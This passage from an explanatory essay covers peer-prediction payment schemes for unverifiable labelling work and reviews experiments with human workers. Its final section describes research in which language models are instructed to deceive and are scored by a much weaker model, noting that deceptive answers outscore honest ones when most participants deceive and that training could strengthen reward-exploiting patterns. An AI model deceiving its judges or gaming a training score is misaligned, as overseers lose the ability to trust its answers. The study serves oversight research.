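2. Over many rounds she tries out different prices per point.
3. At each price she observes how often two workers' labels match. If the share is m, their average accuracy is ½ + ½√(2m − 1). A match rate of 62.5%, for instance, implies an accuracy of 75%.
4. She uses what she has learned from one group to set the price for the other.

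The last step addresses workers who slack in early rounds to make the principal think effort is expensive and raise the price. It ensures that a worker's own labels never affect his price. Two groups of workers could still slack to raise each other's prices if they were in touch.

Liu and Chen prove that the principal's total loss from not knowing the best price grows no faster than about T^(3/4), where T is the number of rounds. Her average loss per round therefore shrinks, but halving it takes about 16 times as many rounds, so the scheme suits a principal who needs labels for a long time.

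The proof assumes that all workers have the same accuracy, that this accuracy is above one half even without effort, that costs are independent, and that workers settle on the equilibrium that pays them best. If they label by file name instead, their labels always match, and the formula in step 3 gives perfect accuracy at any price. The principal would then wrongly conclude that a tiny price is enough.

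### Who takes part

Both learning schemes pay a small base amount for every label so that everybody takes part, but this also attracts people who intend to guess. *Dwelling on the Negative* (Witkowski, Bachrach and colleagues, 2013) studies the opposite approach, in which the principal pays for agreement and may fine workers for disagreement, so that only workers above a certain quality take part and make the effort.

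Suppose the running example has equal numbers of three kinds of worker, who are right 70%, 80% and 90% of the time when they make the effort. The principal pays a bonus of 5.56 for a match and charges no fines. If everybody works, colleagues are right 80% of the time on average. Effort then adds 0.67 to the average pay of the weakest workers, which is too little to make it worthwhile, so they guess and earn 2.78 per label on average. Their guessing lowers average accuracy to 73%, and the middle group then does better by guessing too. Once the middle group guesses, the best workers also do better by guessing.

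If the principal instead pays 2.78 for a match and charges 2.78 for a mismatch, the reward for effort is the same, but a worker who guesses earns zero on average. The weakest workers would lose money by working, so they stay away, and the labels improve as a result. The remaining workers are now compared with colleagues who are right 85% of the time. After the cost of effort, the middle group keeps 0.17 per label and the best workers keep 0.56.

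A platform that can't collect fines directly would have to deduct them from money the worker has already earned there. Careful workers would be fined too, since the middle group would still incur a fine on 29% of their labels. Zhang and Schoenebeck consider non-negative pay crucial for attracting workers who dislike risk, and fines would drive away some people who would have done good work.

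## Experiments with people and with language models

The wage calculations assume that people notice which strategy pays best and follow it. Researchers have proved many theorems that rely on this assumption but tested it much less often. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, reviewed more than 25 schemes for rewarding reports that nobody can check and called the evidence for them "sparse and generally weak". Many of the experiments he covers asked people only for things they already knew, such as whether they recognised a name. These experiments can show whether people report honestly, but not whether they will do the work, which a buyer of labels also needs to know.

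### Honesty that takes no effort

The clearest warning against peer prediction is the candy game that Gao and colleagues ran on Mechanical Turk. The two candies were chocolates and gummy bears, and in one of the game's five versions, players drifted towards claiming the more common one. The five versions together included 861 games and 1,988 American workers.

| Payment per round | Players per game | What happened |
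|---|---|---|
| $1.50 for a match on chocolate, $1.20 for a match on gummy bears | 3 | Around 46% of groups ended up all claiming chocolate and 5% ended up honest |
| $1.50 for any match | 3 | 36% of groups ended up all claiming gummy bears, the more common candy, and under 4% ended up honest |
| A rule under which identical claims are not an equilibrium | 4 | No group ended up honest, and over half of the players claimed almost at random |
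| $0.15 each if all claims are identical, about $0.50 each if all are honest | 4 | No group ended up honest, and 26% of the players were always claiming chocolate by the end |
| A flat $0.90 | 1 | Two-thirds of the players were honest in every round |

The fourth version matters most for the theory, because it uses the usual remedy of making lazy agreement pay less than honesty. The players avoided lazy agreement but didn't become honest, and they averaged $0.57, more than the $0.50 honesty would have earned. The rule paid $1.50 to anyone who claimed chocolate when exactly two of the other three did. If three players always claim chocolate and the fourth always claims gummy bears, they average $1.15. This isn't an equilibrium, since the fourth player earns $0.10 and could get $0.15 by joining the others, but real players don't have to play an equilibrium.

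The flat-pay players were alone and saw nobody else's claims, so they had neither a reason to lie nor anyone to imitate. They received their candy whether or not they did anything, and the easiest thing to do was to report it. In the running example, a worker on a flat wage saves 1 by not looking, so the easiest thing to do is guess. The game therefore makes flat pay look better than it would be in labelling. It also can't show the main benefit of peer prediction, which is getting people to look. Gao and colleagues suggest that peer prediction may suit tasks in which honesty takes much more effort than strategic answers do.

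The game could overstate how easily labellers would coordinate, because players could follow one another's claims for 20 or 30 rounds with the payments displayed, which few labellers can do. It could also understate this, because agreeing on a false claim would save labellers work but saved the players none.

In other experiments, researchers don't explain the payment rule and only tell people that honest answers will earn them the most. Lehmann calls this the *intimidation method*. Researchers have mostly used it with the Bayesian truth serum, and he finds that it improves accuracy slightly but reliably. In an experiment by Weaver and Prelec, people donating real money gave 44% of their earnings. Those asked only what they would give said 77%, and those who had also read that honesty paid best said 47%. In an experiment by Barrage and Lee, 40% of students voted for a donation when it was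 real and 81% when it was hypothetical. Telling students that honesty paid best lowered the hypothetical figure only to 66%.

These results are evidence about the assurance, not the payment rule, and Lehmann points out that the method would work just as well with no rule behind it. The assurance isn't strictly true, since honesty is best under the truth serum only if other people are honest too. In another experiment, Weaver and Prelec gave no assurance and only showed people a running score while they marked the names they recognised. Some of the names were invented, and people claimed to recognise fewer of these as the survey went on. This is weak evidence that people can learn to be honest from the scores alone.

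### When the answer takes work

Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011) gave online workers a real task, classifying the content of websites, and compared many social and financial incentives. Workers were most accurate when a financial incentive came with a prompt to think about how others would answer. One of these treatments described the Bayesian truth serum to workers. Accuracy reflects both effort and honesty, and because these treatments combined money with a prompt, it is hard to say whether the money or the prompt mattered.

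Faltings, Pu and colleagues (2014), in *Incentives to Counter Bias in Human Computation*, reused that description of the truth serum and got the opposite result. Workers on Mechanical Turk counted the cameras, phones and binoculars in a photograph of a crowd, which contained 34. Some workers first read that such images showed 60 devices on average, which was meant to bias their answers toward 60. Others got a correct hint of 34 or no hint. The researchers posted about 100 tasks for each of 14 combinations of hint and payment.

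| Payment | Error with no hint | Error with a hint of 60 | Error with a hint of 34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat $0.05 | 1.07 | 5.63 | 2.94 |
| $0.01, plus $0.04 for a "reasonable" count | 2.25 | 6.66 | 9.10 |
| $0.01, plus $0.04 for matching another worker within 1 | 0.35 | 3.34 | 2.42 |
| $0.01, plus a peer truth serum bonus | not tested | 0.80 | 2.17 |
| Bayesian truth serum | 7.23 | 11.74 | 8.16 |

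The peer truth serum here was a simplified version of the rule that pays more for a match on a rarer label. A match close to the average the worker had read about earned $0.01, and a match anywhere else earned $0.06. With the false hint, this scheme reduced the error from 5.63 to 0.80, a difference that chance would rarely produce. The plain bonus for agreement reduced the error to 3.34, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The Bayesian truth serum did worst, apparently because it confused people. The share of workers who found the task difficult rose from 9% to 28.5%.

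These averages are probably quite noisy. When Faltings and colleagues paid a flat $0.01 instead of $0.05, the error with the false hint was only 2.84, and lower pay is unlikely to have made people more careful. The error is also the distance between the average answer and the correct count of 34, so overcounts and undercounts cancel out. It therefore measures a group's shared bias, which matters to a principal who averages many answers, but not how carefully each person counted.

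*Peer betting to elicit unverifiable information* (Baillon, Peker and van der Zee, 2025) reports the most direct test of effort, an experiment run in 2020 with 210 students on Prolific. In each of ten rounds, a student saw two boxes of yellow and blue balls and had to guess which one a virtual coin flip had selected. Before guessing, the student could see a ball drawn from the selected box by correctly counting the zeros in a grid of zeros and ones. Whether a student did the counting is a direct measure of effort.

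All the students were promised £3.25. One group received nothing more. A second group won 20p for each correct pick and lost 20p for each wrong one. The third group's extra pay depended on the other participants' picks. The researchers announced the share of people who could be expected to pick each box. A student gained a penny for every percentage point by which the actual share picking the student's box exceeded the announced share, and lost a penny for every point by which it fell short. If the announced share was 60% and 82% of the others picked the same box as the student, the student earned 22p.

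In the running example, a worker whose signal is A expects 68% of a large group of diligent colleagues to write A, while the announced share is 50%. She therefore earns 0.18 of the stake on average, the same as under the rule that subtracts chance agreement, and a stake of 5.56 just covers her effort. If everybody gives the same answer, the rule cancels all bets and nobody earns anything.

Compared with flat pay, paying for accuracy raised the share of rounds in which students did the counting by 23 percentage points. Betting raised it by 16 points, or by 14 after Baillon and colleagues allowed for differences between participants and tasks. The 95% confidence interval for the 16-point estimate is 5 to 27, so betting may have been much weaker than pay for accuracy or just as strong. The flat-pay group also counted a good deal, which a model of workers who care only about money and effort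 doesn't predict. The stakes were low. For one pair of boxes, seeing a ball would raise the chance of a correct pick from 50% to about 70%, which was worth about 8p to a student in the accuracy group.

Baillon and colleagues then asked UK residents eight questions about breaking Covid-19 guidance. People whose pay depended on the bets admitted more breaches than people on flat pay. Nobody knows how often they had broken the rules, so this counts as an improvement only if people tend to hide or forget breaches, which is plausible.

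Lehmann also describes a study by Karger and colleagues, who gave 1,284 people on Prolific ten forecasting tasks. Some received flat pay, some earned more if their forecasts proved accurate, and some earned more for coming close to the forecasts of a separate, highly skilled team. The last two groups spent about the same amount of time, consulted about as many sources and were about equally accurate. Both were more accurate than the group on flat pay. But the researchers paid the skilled team for accuracy, so its forecasts acted as trusted reports. The study therefore supports checks against a trusted source more than peer prediction. Garcin and Faltings (2014), in *Swissnoise*, compared peer prediction with prediction markets, in which people trade on future events, on a public polling site. The two performed similarly, but this study also tested forecasts and not effort.

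In a paper on trusted reports, Gao and colleagues call the experimental record mixed, with the candy game on one side and the studies by Shaw and by Faltings on the other. Much of the conflict comes from the designs. Paying for agreement helped when people had a reason to be lazy and did harm when they would have been honest anyway. In the candy game, the honest answer took the least effort, and the same people played together for at least 20 rounds. In the counting task, the answer that took the least effort was often a misleading number that workers had just read, and the researchers discarded the data of anyone who had already seen the photograph.

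For a buyer of labels, the box experiment is the best guide to effort, and the candy game is the best guide to what happens when the same workers keep meeting. Neither experiment combined effortful work with repeated play, the setting in which the theory predicts workers will be most tempted to agree without working. A bonus for agreement therefore looks reasonable for short jobs among strangers, but the buyer should add some trusted reports once workers have time to learn one another's habits.

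### Classrooms and grant applications

Teachers have used staff checks to keep students careful when they have to grade one another every week. Wright, Thornton and Leyton-Brown (2015) used the peer-review system *Mechanical TA* for weekly essays in a class of about 70 students, and reported on three years of its use. Students began with practice reviews. Teaching assistants then evaluated every review by students who had not yet shown that they could review well, and spot-checked the others. Wright and colleagues present evidence that the system helped students learn, and say the course could not have had weekly essays if staff had to grade them all.

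This shows that a course can run this way, but not how much the checks contributed. Students had practice, feedback from staff and the risk of a check all at once, and any of these could have made them more careful. Separating the effects would require a comparison with students who knew that nobody would check their reviews. A later version, which Zarkoob and Leyton-Brown (2024) describe in *Mechanical TA 2*, estimates how well each student grades, uses the estimates to decide which reviews staff should check, and lets students appeal. It has run in four offerings of a large undergraduate class.

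There is less evidence on peer prediction in classrooms. Radanovic and colleagues tried the peer truth serum on peer grading in a real class, and Lehmann reports a small but statistically significant improvement. Timko and colleagues found much the same with online workers. Both teams explained only the scheme's basic features, and Lehmann doubts that participants understood the rest. In *Practical Peer Prediction for Peer Assessment*, Shnayder and Parkes applied several rules to three million existing grades from the online-course platform edX. This simulation can show how much the scores vary, but not how students would behave if the scores counted.

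In a 2013 pilot, the US National Science Foundation had applicants rank one another's proposals, and applicants improved their own chances of a grant if their rankings closely matched those of the other reviewers. Such a prize is worth much more than a few cents, so it gives applicants a strong reason to take the job seriously. It also discourages them from marking down a strong rival, provided that the other reviewers rank that rival honestly. But it rewards applicants for ranking proposals as others are likely to, perhaps by favouring a famous laboratory or a fashionable topic, which, like an essay's length, can be judged with little effort.

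It is hard to tell from such a programme whether the prize made people read more carefully. An evaluator can easily measure how closely the rankings agree, but agreement would rise whether applicants read more carefully or got better at guessing what others would favour. A fair test would offer the prize to a random half of the reviewers and compare both halves' rankings with those of a panel of trusted experts.

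### Scoring language models against one another

As AI models become more capable, people who train and test them face the buyer's problem, because the judge may not be able to tell a correct answer from a convincing one. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use peer prediction to get round this. Several models, the participants, answer the same question. A separate and often much weaker model does the scoring. (The paper calls it the expert.)

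1. The scoring model estimates how likely it was that one participant would give the answer that it gave.
2. It reads a second participant's answer and estimates that probability again.
3. The second participant's score is the logarithm of the new probability minus the logarithm of the old one. It is positive if reading the second answer made the first easier to predict.
4. The participants swap roles until each has been scored against the others.

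In the running example, a scoring model with the correct statistics would first assign each label a probability of 0.5. Given the second worker's report, it would assign 0.68 to the label reported and 0.32 to the other. A match would score 0.31 and a mismatch −0.45, for an average of 0.066. This is the mutual information of the two reports, equal to the 0.096 bits calculated earlier but in natural-logarithm units. A language model can assign a probability to any text, so the method also works for essays and mathematical arguments.

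Qiu and colleagues prove that if all the models share the same beliefs about how answers are related, answering honestly is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any model a higher average reward. They also prove that if the models' beliefs differ, honesty is still approximately an equilibrium when there are enough participants and enough scoring models.

The second theorem can require very many participants and scoring models. Its formula contains two constants, one limiting how strongly answers can be related and one limiting how far beliefs can differ. Suppose the constants add up to 2 and there should be a 95% probability that no participant can gain more than 0.1 by deviating. With two possible answers, the formula requires about 1,300 participants and as many scoring models. With free text of up to about a thousand characters, it requires about 1.6 million of each. Smaller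 numbers may be enough in practice, but the theorem doesn't explain the success of the training experiment, which used four participants and one scoring model.

In that experiment, the participants were four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, and one copy had instructions to deceive. The scoring model had only 0.135 billion parameters. The questions came from a set of 37,079 in 85 subjects, and the researchers used the correct answers only to measure accuracy afterwards. They trained a model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the one with the higher peer-prediction score, and it recovered most of the lost accuracy. This worked better than asking a model to judge the answers directly, even when that judge had 7 billion parameters.

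Qiu and colleagues also tested whether the scores could tell honest models from deceptive ones. A direct judge did worse than random guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times its size. Peer prediction became more reliable as the size gap grew, and still worked when the participant was more than 100 times larger than the scoring model. They explain that a strong scoring model can work out the answer by itself, so it gets little extra information from a participant's answer.

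The scores are much less dependable in other conditions. When Qiu and colleagues compared scores with the correctness of individual answers, the correlation was 0.19 for a scoring model with 0.5 billion parameters, −0.04 for one with 3 billion and −0.16 for one with 7 billion. They point out that correlations with a yes-or-no outcome tend to be low, but this doesn't explain the two negative ones. A judge with 7 billion parameters reached 0.24. When they averaged the scores by subject, the correlation with accuracy was about 0.8 in mathematics and biology, close to zero in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

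With four participants and a scoring model of 7 billion parameters, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones once at least half of the participants were deceptive. A scoring model of 0.36 billion parameters generally still gave honest answers higher scores. This is another instance of the coordination problem, and the theorems don't cover collusion.

The score might also reward answers for resembling one another. Qiu and colleagues tested this with three honest and three deceptive participants from different model families, and again found that peer prediction worked better when the scoring model was much weaker. But the answers were typically 300 to 1,000 words long, and most of each was reasoning, which dominates the score. A shared turn of phrase could therefore raise the score without making the conclusion any truer, as a shared file name does for human labellers.

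### A training reward is not a contract

In Qiu and colleagues' experiment, a training algorithm changed the model so that answers like the high-scoring ones became more likely. The model was offered no contract and didn't need to know that the scores existed. A worker, by contrast, learns the payment rule, compares what he would earn by working with what he would earn by guessing, and may decide to leave instead. Because the model had no effort to save and couldn't refuse the job, the experiment can't show how large a reward would have to be to make anyone work.

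The model instructed to deceive was also following those instructions, not trying to earn a higher score. The experiment therefore shows that the scores can distinguish deceptive answers from honest ones when most participants are honest, but it doesn't show that a model trying to earn a high score would stop deceiving.

Training can also be more dangerous than a contract. Two human labellers have to think of exploiting file names and agree on a convention, but repeated training can produce such a pattern by chance and strengthen it without anyone intending to cheat. The experiment hardly tested this, because the researchers collected the pairs of answers in advance, so the model could not try new answers and learn which ones raised its score.

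Malenfant's text game is closer to a worker's situation because the models read the payoffs before they chose. But Fable 5 usually acted against its own payoff in that game, so someone who pays a model by contract can't assume it will choose whatever pays it most.
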